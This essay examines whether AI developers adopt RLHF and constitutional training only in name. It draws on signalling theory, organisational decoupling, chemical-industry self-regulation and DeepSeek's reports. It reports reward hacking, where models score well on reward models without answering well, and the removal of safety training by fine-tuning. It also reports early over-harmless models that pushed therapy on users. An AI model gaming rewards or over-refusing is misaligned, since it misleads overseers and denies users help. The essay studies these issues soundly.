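# Nominal adoption of AI safety techniques by less careful developers

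## What do RLHF and constitutional training involve, and what is adoption in name only?

Nominal adoption of an AI safety technique means claiming to use the technique while doing too little of the work that would make the claim informative. The concern is mostly about two ways of training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. Constitutional training has a model criticise, revise or rank answers using a written list of principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites statements from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic indicating that they use or used RLHF, and Anthropic published the constitutional method in 2022. Because the papers are public, a "fast follower" (a developer that reproduces the leaders' published methods within months) can use both methods, and any developer can claim to use them.

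Critics suspect that some developers say they use RLHF or constitutional training to look responsible, reassure users or hold off regulation, while testing little. Judging that suspicion requires distinguishing between what a developer claims, what evaluation it publishes, how its models behave and whether the claim changed anyone's mind. It also requires knowing what the methods do, because their names are less informative than they seem.

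### RLHF step by step

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline to answer them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the further stages OpenAI used to turn its pretrained model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

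OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers give 36), and OpenAI used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score.

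The link between numbers and choices goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They assumed that the chance of a person preferring one item depends on the difference between the two scores. For two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), the rule is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the human choices as closely as possible.

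In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant answers about 31,000 more prompts with no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI subtracts a penalty from the score as the assistant drifts from the version trained on demonstrations, because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and an assistant optimized hard enough against it will find answers that score well without being good.

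Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured that effect at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained assistants with one reward model and graded them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so a rising reward is poor evidence that a model has improved.

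Developers have since varied the method. Direct preference optimisation, for instance, trains directly on the comparisons without a reward model, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) notes.

### Constitutional training

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) starts from a model that RLHF has made helpful and that readily assists with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives a fixed instruction to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it writes that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. A second instruction tells it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the hacking.

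The researchers ran this cycle four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing at random from 16 principles each time. They then trained a fresh pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

A second phase replaces the human comparisons about harm with a model's judgements. The newly trained model produces two answers to a harmful prompt. Another model then estimates which is better according to a principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. These judgements, together with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, are used to train the reward model. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF.

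Choosing the principles took little effort. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues describe their choice as "fairly ad hoc" and made for research purposes, and they found that using more principles did not raise the harmlessness score. Readers can therefore learn much more from a published constitution about what the developer was aiming for than about how the training turned out.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues also warned that by reducing the need for human feedback, their method makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested or observed. This bears directly on nominal adoption, because a developer could complete constitutional training correctly even if hardly anyone had read the model's answers.

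### Where the safety content lies

Neither RLHF nor constitutional training is specific to preventing harm. Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train software to play Atari games and, with about an hour of human feedback, to make a simulated robot do a backflip. Bai and colleagues expected the constitutional method to work for changing a model's writing style or giving it a persona, and warned that it would also make "pernicious systems" easier to train. Developers have to add safety through the prompts, the instructions to the people or models doing the judging, the principles, and the weight given to harmlessness relative to other goals.

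Anthropic's RLHF work shows how much hangs on those choices. Bai, Jones and colleagues gathered two separate sets of comparisons. In one, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful answer; in the other, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful answer. A reward model trained on either set alone did much worse than chance on the other. Someone who trains on helpfulness alone, in other words, gets a reward model that tends to favour the harmful answer. The researchers also tried setting the balance with an explicit weight, λ, on the errors that training tries to reduce:

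total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ, the weight given to harmlessness in reward model training, from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest reward model and 1.5% for the largest. Training with λ set to zero, which gives harmlessness no weight, is still RLHF.

Suppose two developers, A and B, take the same pretrained model, prompts and code. Developer A tells its labellers to pick the more useful answer. Developer B does the same but adds that they must prefer an answer that declines and explains why over one that helps someone do harm. To use invented scores for the wifi question, A's reward model gives working instructions 2 points and a polite refusal 0, which predicts that A's labellers would choose the instructions 88% of the time. B's reward model gives the instructions −1 and the refusal 1, which predicts that B's labellers would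 choose the instructions 12% of the time. Reinforcement learning then pushes A's assistant towards the instructions and B's towards the refusal. The two assistants may be impossible to tell apart when asked for a pasta recipe, and both developers can truthfully say that theirs was trained with RLHF.

An experiment by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues supports the example. They scored models throughout training on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, using 64 hostile prompts and 256 answers to each. The model trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone became more harmful as training went on, while the model trained with RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness became less harmful, as did the constitutional models. The exact scores are not very reliable, because the prompts were hand-picked and the raters may have used the scale differently, but the same technique produced opposite trends depending on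 what it rewarded.

The closest published example to developer A is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. OpenAI asked its labellers to bear harmful output in mind, but it put helpfulness to the user first during training and told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues reported that, as a consequence, the models in most cases follow the user's instruction even where that could lead to real harm. A leading laboratory had therefore disclosed both that it used RLHF and that the resulting models would not reliably refuse.

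A developer with no interest in safety would still have reason to use RLHF, so a company's use of it is almost no evidence, in either direction, of how careful the company is. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning took under 2% of the computation that had gone into GPT-3. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that RLHF improved their larger models on nearly every standard language test, and that it helped with programming. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) likewise says that RLHF for helpfulness makes an erratic pretrained model usable.

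### Training is not evaluation

Training changes a model, and evaluation measures what the changed model does. Readers can easily overlook this distinction when a developer writes "we align our models with RLHF".

OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT again show that knowing how a model was trained is not enough to predict how it will behave. When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When a prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, presumably because it had become better at following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

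A safety evaluation of this sort tests whether a particular model behaves harmfully. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could give serious help with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or could evade human control. A model trained to refuse such requests may still have these capabilities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites research showing that further training, or removing selected neurons, undoes RLHF's safety effects relatively easily. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download and modify. A developer that has checked only whether its finished chatbot declines bad requests does not yet know what the model can do for a person who removes the refusals.

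The human judgements that training relies on need checking too. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Bai, Jones and colleagues reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Most major RLHF papers omit agreement statistics from their methodology sections, according to a review that *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* cites.

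*Security practices in AI development* (2025) draws a harsher conclusion from the narrow range of people whose preferences count. It argues that without guarantees of participation and diversity, RLHF as practised does more for product development and public statements about safety than for safety guarantees. The argument is conceptual and has no measurements to support it. If it is correct, it applies to leading developers as much as to those who copy them.

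### What makes adoption nominal

Nominal adoption has three parts: a public claim, thin work behind it, and an audience meant to rely on it.

How much a developer needs to do depends on what it claims. "We used RLHF so that the model follows instructions" needs very little support. To say "Our model is safe because we trained it with RLHF", a developer needs preference data about harm, a test of the finished model, and some sign that a bad result could have delayed or changed the release. A developer that meets these requirements has adopted the technique substantively, even if its model still has faults.

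The audience matters because a claim can mislead only if someone is supposed to act on it. Outsiders can judge this by where the claim appears, which is easier to see than its purpose. A sentence in a submission to a legislature, or in the safety section of a model card (the document that describes a model's training, tests and limits), invites reliance in a way that a remark in an engineering talk does not. This test does not require proof of an intention to deceive, since a marketing department may believe its own claims.

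Several other situations look much like adoption in name only to an outsider, and unpublished testing is the hardest to distinguish from it. A developer may test thoroughly but keep the results private, perhaps because they would help attackers or because nobody required their release. An outsider would see the same thing if the developer had run no tests, and so can conclude only that the developer has not published evidence of testing.

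Honest attempts to apply these techniques also fail. Many of Anthropic's early RLHF models overlearned harmlessness so much that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure, and OpenAI's training left bias roughly unchanged. Both laboratories had made a serious attempt, and both published the failure. A model's bad behaviour is evidence about adoption only when combined with some record of what the developer tried and how it responded to the results.

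Some developers use RLHF only to improve capability and don't claim that it does anything else. A company that trains a coding assistant on programmers' preferences, and describes it that way, has made no safety claim that it would need to back up with tests for harm.

A developer that publishes nothing about safety may be reckless, but it is not adopting a technique in name only, because it has not claimed to use one. The distinction matters because the remedy for concealment is a duty to disclose, while the remedy for overstatement is a penalty for false claims.

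### "Safetywashing"

The broader suspicion is commonly called "safetywashing", which means presenting a product, a practice or a piece of research as safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. Scholl (2022) proposed the term, by analogy with greenwashing, in *Safetywashing*, a July post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One reader replied that people in AI ethics had been using it in 2018. Scholl's example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood it, part of the company's case was that the work involved collecting feedback about people's preferences, which RLHF relies on. He admitted that he knew the company only from its website. He also granted that greenwashing often does some environmental good. The same could be true here,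 because a thinly tested model with some harmlessness training may well be safer than one with none.

In January 2023 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *beware safety washing*, listed ways to safety-wash, including picking whichever safety paradigm is convenient and setting up a safety team with little power. Other critics on the forum argued that OpenAI and Anthropic, the firms that followers would later imitate, use alignment work to market themselves as safety-conscious. In the critics' view, this helps the firms avoid stricter safety mandates and attract idealistic engineers.

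A commenter on *beware safety washing* objected that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions or inspect how it treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. This is still a good objection to accusing a laboratory of safetywashing because it has backed a different research programme. It applies much less to nominal adoption, where the question is whether a developer did what its own claim implies: whether it collected data about harm, whether it tested the model, and whether anything depended on the outcome. Someone with access can answer those questions without knowing how to make AI safe.

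The word has since taken on other meanings. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues apply it to gains in general capability that developers or researchers misrepresent as advances in safety. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 conference paper, uses it for the way current evaluations systematically overestimate models' safety, which can happen even when no developer has claimed anything.

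## Why would a developer claim a safety technique without the work behind it?

A developer benefits when people believe it is careful. Customers may prefer its product, engineers may prefer to work there, and officials may leave it alone. It can earn that reputation by doing safety work or by merely claiming to have done it, which is easier. Whether a false claim is worth making depends on the effort and risk involved, and above all on whether these are greater for a careless developer than for a careful one.

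### When a claim separates the careful from the careless

The standard economic model of this problem comes from the labour market. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works through an example in which an employer cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive ones 2. Education does not make anyone more productive in this example, but y units of it cost a less productive applicant y and a more productive one only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Applicants therefore buy either exactly y* or none, since any other amount adds cost without raising their pay.

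With the threshold at 1.5, a weak applicant who studies gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying. A strong applicant who studies gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. Only strong applicants study, so the employer's belief about education is correct. If the threshold were 0.5, everyone would study, and if it were 2.5, nobody would. Education sorts the applicants only when the threshold is between 1 and 2. Spence's general point is that a signal can distinguish people only if it is easier to acquire for those who have the quality in question.

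The same reasoning applies with developers as the applicants and customers or regulators as the employer. A safety claim separates careful developers from careless ones only if:

cost to a careful developer < benefit of being believed < cost to a careless developer

Suppose, for illustration, that being believed is worth 10 units to a developer. Writing "we align our models with RLHF" in a model card takes about 0.1 units of effort for careful and careless developers alike, because most will have used RLHF anyway to make the model usable. Both gain 9.9 units overall, so both write the sentence. A reader who thought 30% of developers were careful should still think so after reading it.

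Even if most readers notice this and stop giving the claim any weight, it can stay in every model card for a long time. A developer that gains 0.2 from the claim and loses 0.1 by making it still has a reason to make it, and one that left it out might attract suspicion.

Now suppose developers can publish a safety evaluation that an independent body has checked. A careful developer already runs such tests for its own purposes, so it pays only for the checking, which costs 4. A careless developer has to hire people, build the tests, fix whatever they reveal and perhaps delay a release, which costs 15 in total. If the benefit of publishing is 10, only the careful developer publishes.

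| What the developer does | Benefit of being believed | Careful developer's gain | Careless developer's gain | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the technique | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | Both |
| Publishes a checked test | 10 | 6 | −5 | Careful only |
| Publishes a checked test | 20 | 16 | 5 | Both |

In the last row, the benefit doubles, perhaps because a large customer starts to require checked tests. Careless developers then find it worthwhile to spend 15 on the tests, which no longer show who was careful to begin with. But if most of that money went on repairing the model, the public has gained a safer model, which matters more than knowing how careful its developer was. The public gains nothing if the money went on coaching the model to pass. Spence's example lacks this distinction, which is crucial for AI, because education in his example does not make workers more productive.

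His example also suggests why careful developers might not press for checked tests. Without signalling, the employer pays everyone the average. If 20% of applicants are weak, the average is 1.8, and strong applicants would rather accept that than study and end up with 1.25. If 80% are weak, the average is 1.2, so strong applicants are better off studying. Weak applicants always lose from signalling, because their pay falls from the average to 1. So in an industry the public broadly trusts, careful and careless developers may both be content if nobody starts proving their safety claims.

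If readers accept safety claims that take little effort to make, a leading laboratory has the same reason as a trailing one to do no more than make them.

### What a penalty adds

A penalty can give words the difference in cost that they otherwise lack. Suppose that a regulator fines developers for false safety claims and catches one false claim in ten. A careless developer gains 9.9 from the claim and expects to lose a tenth of the fine, F. The fine deters it only if:

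0.1 × F > 9.9, so F > 99

To deter a false claim, the fine has to be about ten times what the claim is worth to the developer, because nine in ten developers who lie aren't caught. If exposure also takes away the benefit, a fine of about nine times that amount is enough. Better detection reduces the necessary fine much more. If a regulator caught half of all false claims, the fine would only have to be about twice what the claim is worth.

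With a fine of 100, the claim still costs an honest developer 0.1 but costs a careless one 10.1. That satisfies the condition for separation, so the claim becomes informative. Mistakes by the regulator weaken this effect but don't necessarily eliminate it. If the regulator wrongly fined 2% of honest developers, the claim would cost them 2.1, and they would still make it. If it fined honest developers as often as careless ones, the claim would cost everyone 10.1, and honest developers would stop making it too.

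Developers can be fined only for claims that could be false. A developer that trained purely for helpfulness can truthfully write "we used RLHF", even if readers take the sentence to be about safety. A careless developer facing fines can therefore replace "we tested this model for help with biological weapons" with "safety is central to how we train". Penalties do little good unless customers and officials also learn to discount vague claims.

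### Decoupling

Signalling theory makes the careless developer a calculator. Sociologists who study organisations have a different explanation, in which nobody need be calculating at all.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, began with the gap between an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and stated procedures) and what its staff actually do. They argued that organisations often adopt structures because these are considered proper in law, in the professions and in public opinion, whether or not the structures help with the work. They applied the same argument to techniques, writing that using an accepted technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

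Such structures often get in the way of the work, and an organisation that inspected itself closely would document its own inconsistencies. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations instead keep the structure but loosen its connection to daily activity, which they called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and substitute categories of activity for results. In their example, hospitals treat patients and avoid looking too closely at cure rates. A developer that says "We align our models" is likewise reporting an activity without its result.

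The theory fits some parts of an AI company better than others. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find an organisation's output hard to judge, and close management where they can judge it easily. Customers quickly notice when a model writes bad code, but they will probably never find out whether it could help someone make a pathogen. On this reasoning, the same people could manage a company's coding performance rigorously and its safety work ceremonially.

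Meyer and Rowan observed that outsiders such as accrediting bodies, boards and government agencies also tend to accept credentials at face value, because inspecting everything would be disruptive and imply distrust. They insisted that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent", and that staff who believe in a structure may work hard behind the scenes to make it succeed. A safety team with a grand title and little power might therefore do real good over time.

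Their article is theoretical, but later fieldwork supports the idea that motives vary. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without coordinating with each other, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. An outsider who finds a gap at an AI developer therefore cannot infer the motive from it.

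In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. Policy–practice decoupling occurs when an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. Means–ends decoupling occurs when an organisation carries out a policy faithfully, but the policy does little to achieve its stated purpose. They considered means–ends decoupling more common and more consequential, and associated it with increasingly complex internal structures, constant reform and resources diverted from core goals.

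An AI developer that announces harmlessness training but never collects any data about harm has a policy–practice gap. If it collects the data and trains on them conscientiously, but any user can get around the model's refusals, it has a means–ends gap. Nominal adoption is mainly a policy–practice problem, which an auditor with access to the company's records can detect. Detecting a means–ends gap requires testing the model, because the records will be in order. Leading laboratories are as exposed to means–ends gaps as anyone, since nobody has yet shown which training methods make a highly capable model safe.

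More monitoring can encourage means–ends decoupling. Bromley and Powell traced it partly to pressure for accountability in fields where it is unclear how means relate to ends. If regulators demanded proof that a developer had trained on 100,000 harmful prompts, the developer would probably comply, but the regulators might learn little about the model.

### Evidence from the chemical industry

Both theories predict that organisations will adopt cheap, respectable-looking programmes without changing much of what they do. Environmental researchers have checked this against pollution records.

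The best-known case is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in October 1989. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. According to Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of trade associations, such codes have emerged in industries that citizens and government see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

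King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, described a programme that required every member of an industry association to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes included practices such as running a waste-reduction programme, but set no emissions targets. Firms assessed their own progress each year and the chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the firm had to verify it. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for failing to comply.

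King and Lenox used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which larger US factories must report emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and industry would emit. They then scored each facility on how far its emissions differed from that estimate, so a firm in a dirty industry could still score well.

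Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were large firms, firms with well-known names and firms in more polluting lines of business. Poor performers may join for cover or, as King and Lenox acknowledged, because they have the most to learn from a programme that shares good practice.

If learning had been the main effect, members should then have improved faster than comparable non-members. King and Lenox found that members' scores improved by 0.045 a year less, on a scale where firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. This small difference was statistically significant, but not when they controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, which meant estimating the effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore advised caution about concluding that membership slowed improvement, but were more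 confident that it had not sped it up.

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association had plenty of good news to report. But after 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have shifted public attention to non-members.

The study's main firm-level model accounted for less than 7% of the variation in firms' improvement, members may have reported their emissions more scrupulously than others, and the programme may have improved things other than toxic emissions. Despite these limits, the study is strong evidence against inferring good performance from membership. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, so an observer in 1990 had no good reason to take the Responsible Care logo as a sign of a cleaner firm.

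### Certificates and selective disclosure

Responsible Care lacked outside checks, but even externally certified facilities do not necessarily perform better. Auditors can certify a facility against ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems. In facility-level data, certified and uncertified sites did not differ significantly in environmental performance overall. Certified sites that had implemented the standard well did outperform uncertified ones, but those that had implemented it poorly did not. The certificate attested to a management system that could improve performance, but outsiders could not tell from it whether staff were using the system.

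Other results are more favourable to certification. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) examined US makers of transportation equipment and concluded that encouraging voluntary certification might be an effective way to reduce pollution from large firms. Their 2016 draft, which grouped facilities by how much pollution they released, reported a statistically significant reduction for the top 10%. A standard may therefore work at the facilities that pollute most, even if the certificate is a poor guide to environmental performance across all facilities.

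A company can also mislead by choosing which true things to publish. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, asked when environmental reports reflect accountability and when they are symbolic. Their underlying study, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, followed 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. It looked for firms that appeared open by disclosing relatively benign impacts while hiding their true performance. An AI developer could do the same by publishing a model card full of results on polite refusals with nothing about cyberattacks.

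Firms that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny and more exposure to global norms. Yet dirtier chemical firms tended to join Responsible Care. The risk of being penalised may explain the difference. Any firm can join a programme that nobody verifies with little risk of being caught. But when a conspicuous polluter publishes only flattering figures, campaigners are likely to look for the missing ones, so the most closely watched firms have the most reason to disclose fully.

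If this carries over to AI, the developers most tempted to make empty claims may be obscure ones, whose model cards no journalist or researcher reads. That prediction is based on another industry and could easily be wrong. The study was also observational, so firms in heavily scrutinised countries may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

### A voluntary programme that worked

US nuclear power offers a more encouraging precedent. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In his history of the institute, which King and Lenox drew on, Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

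They pointed to several differences from Responsible Care. INPO dealt with fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition among them, so a company lost less to its rivals by spending on safety. The most important difference was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice chose to pass its own assessment to the commission, which could then inspect the plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. A plant that adopted INPO's standards only on paper therefore risked its licence to operate.

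Based on this comparison, King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions administered by "informed outsiders", people independent enough to be unbiased and knowledgeable enough to detect poor performance. They compared only one success with one disappointment, and the two differed in many ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. But King reached similar conclusions in a later article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The more successful ones often have third parties check compliance, and they give members a forum for revising the rules.

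A safety programme that begins for show can become substantive later, and published evidence of its failure may help. Responsible Care moved in this direction. When the Duke Chronicle reported Lenox's findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

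### Innocent explanations

A developer can end up with a safety claim and no published tests without having tried to mislead anyone.

One reason is size. The careful developer in the numerical example could publish a checked test at a cost of 4 because it already had the staff and the tests. A careful start-up with twelve employees might face a cost of 12. Since the benefit is only 10, it would not publish, and an outsider using the test as a signal would classify it as careless. Costly signals reflect a developer's wealth as well as its care, so a system that relies on them will favour large companies. Small size does not explain an overstated claim, however, because the start-up can write "we have not tested this model for help with cyberattacks" at no cost.

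Another reason is imitation. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations often become alike as each tries to deal rationally with uncertainty. Few people know how to train a safe model, so copying a laboratory that seems to know is a sensible strategy. A team that copies a leader's training recipe may also copy the layout of its model card and repeat a sentence about safety that no one in the company has thought of as a claim. Customers who rely on the sentence are just as misinformed, but asking the team what it tested may be enough to fix the problem.

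The signalling model also treats publication as a choice, but legal duties to publish differ between jurisdictions. Where the law requires publication, a published test is evidence of compliance and much weaker evidence of care than a voluntary one. A developer elsewhere may run the same tests and publish none of them, perhaps because its lawyers worry that a bad result would be used against it in court. Differences in what the two developers publish would then mostly reflect differences between their legal systems.

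### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Spence restricted his model to markets with many signallers who, like most job applicants, appear too rarely to build a reputation. Well-known AI developers are few and release models repeatedly, so the prospect of losing future credibility can deter false claims as a fine would. If being believed is worth 10 per release and exposure would remove that benefit for the next ten releases, a developer stands to lose 100, just above the 99 needed to deter a false claim in the earlier example. A developer that may not survive to a third release has much less to lose.

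Reputation discourages false claims only if the truth comes out, which is less likely with AI safety than with hiring. In Spence's model, an employer learns how productive a worker is some time after taking them on, and adjusts its beliefs before the next round of hiring. But a customer can use a chatbot for years without learning whether its developer tested it for dangerous capabilities. Customers can therefore be wrong about how safe a chatbot is for a long time, and may learn the truth through an accident.

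Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, and anyone with the hardware can study an open-weight model in detail, but a chemical plant's neighbours cannot go in and run experiments. Some false claims about a model's behaviour should therefore be easier to expose than false claims about pollution management.

RLHF also has commercial value, which pollution controls often lack. A chemical firm could join Responsible Care without doing any of the work, but an AI developer that names RLHF has very probably used it. Readers infer for themselves that this made the model safer, and that inference is doubtful. This kind of decoupling is harder to detect than the chemical industry's because the developer really is using the technique.

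The largest difference is in measurement. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required factories to report their emissions of each chemical every year, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no comparable inventory of the harm AI models do or the tests developers run before release, so researchers checking whether AI developers live up to their claims have to start with the developers' own documents.

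## What do fast followers say about their safety training?

Developers describe their training mainly in technical reports and model cards. A technical report is a long paper, written largely for other engineers, about how a company built a model. A model card is usually much shorter and appears on the model's download page. A developer could easily name RLHF or constitutional training in either one to borrow the leaders' reputation.

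In three of four technical reports published since December 2024, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, DeepSeek and Z.ai, present training on feedback as a way to get better answers. Only the fourth report connects the developer's training to a claim about harmlessness, and it also describes the data behind that claim.

### DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI

In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek writes that it employed "the constitutional AI approach" and cites Anthropic's paper. The rest of the passage suggests that DeepSeek wanted the method for a purpose other than safety, although the quoted phrase alone looks like a follower adopting a leader's safety method by name.

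During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used rules to reward answers wherever possible, because a model can't easily game them. For example, a maths problem has a definite result that a rule can check, and a compiler can run a program against test cases. DeepSeek trained a reward model to score answers that rules can't check, such as short stories.

The constitutional passage, which comes later under the heading "Self-Rewarding", deals with the same difficulty. DeepSeek says hard-coding the feedback is impractical in more general scenarios, so for those it had V3 itself evaluate answers and used its votes as feedback. It reports that V3 then did significantly better in "subjective evaluations". It considers the approach very important because a language model can turn unstructured information into rewards, which helps models improve themselves.

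The passage contains no harmful prompts, list of principles or measurement of harm. DeepSeek's examples of the kinds of prompt it used in reinforcement learning are coding, maths, writing, role-playing and question answering. It tested the finished chat model on knowledge, code, maths, Chinese and open-ended conversation. GPT-4 Turbo judged the conversation tests, and on one of them V3 scored 85.5 against 85.2 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These tests measure the quality of the answers, so a model could do well on all of them even if it would help anyone build a weapon.

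*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* includes "Safety" scores from RewardBench, which tests how well a model judges answers. V3 scored 87.0 in this category, and 89.5 when DeepSeek took the majority of six votes. These scores are weak evidence of how safely V3 behaves, because a model can recognise that refusing is the better answer and still comply when a user makes the request.

Two of DeepSeek's phrases could refer to safety. It mentions "notable alignment effects", and it says that with "additional constitutional inputs" V3 can optimise "towards the constitutional direction". Those inputs may have included principles about harm, but DeepSeek doesn't say what they were, and the only improvement it reports is in subjective evaluations. The most natural reading is that DeepSeek borrowed Anthropic's mechanism, in which a model supplies the feedback, and used it to improve answers generally.

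That is a legitimate use of constitutional AI, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had foreseen uses unrelated to harm. It also isn't nominal adoption, because DeepSeek made no safety claim. But secondhand accounts could mislead people. Someone who hears only that DeepSeek trained V3 with constitutional AI will probably assume the aim was harmlessness, which is what Anthropic invented the method for.

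### A safety claim with data behind it

DeepSeek writes much more about safety in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model that reasons at length before answering. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek aimed to improve R1's "helpfulness and harmlessness" as well as its reasoning. It built one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

For helpfulness, DeepSeek used V3 to judge pairs of answers four times each, with the order shuffled, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score. For safety, it collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled safe or unsafe under guidelines set in advance. The resulting safety reward model scores one response at a time instead of comparing two.

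DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, but its reward model for harmlessness scored the reasoning as well. Scoring the reasoning matters because a model like R1 could work out dangerous instructions there and then decline in the summary.

DeepSeek assigned every general query to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and rewarded the answer only for that quality. For example, if a request for a holiday itinerary is in the helpfulness set, the safety reward model doesn't score the answer. If a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi is in the safety set, a curt refusal loses no reward for being unhelpful. Under this design, the balance between the two aims depends partly on how many queries of each kind go into training, whereas Anthropic set it with an explicit weight in its early RLHF work.

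DeepSeek concludes that its mix of rewards and data produced a model that "not only excels in reasoning but also prioritizes helpfulness and harmlessness". This is a safety claim based on a training technique. DeepSeek also describes the data and reports safety tests in a supplement, so it does far more than name a method.

The amount of safety training R1 received is harder to establish. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the final 400. It found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without answering well. The first stage used 32 questions per step. If the last stage did too, those 400 steps covered 12,800 questions, and only some of them can have been about safety. So although the safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts, R1 itself probably saw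 far fewer such prompts in reinforcement learning. It may also have learned to refuse from the example answers it imitated at an earlier stage.

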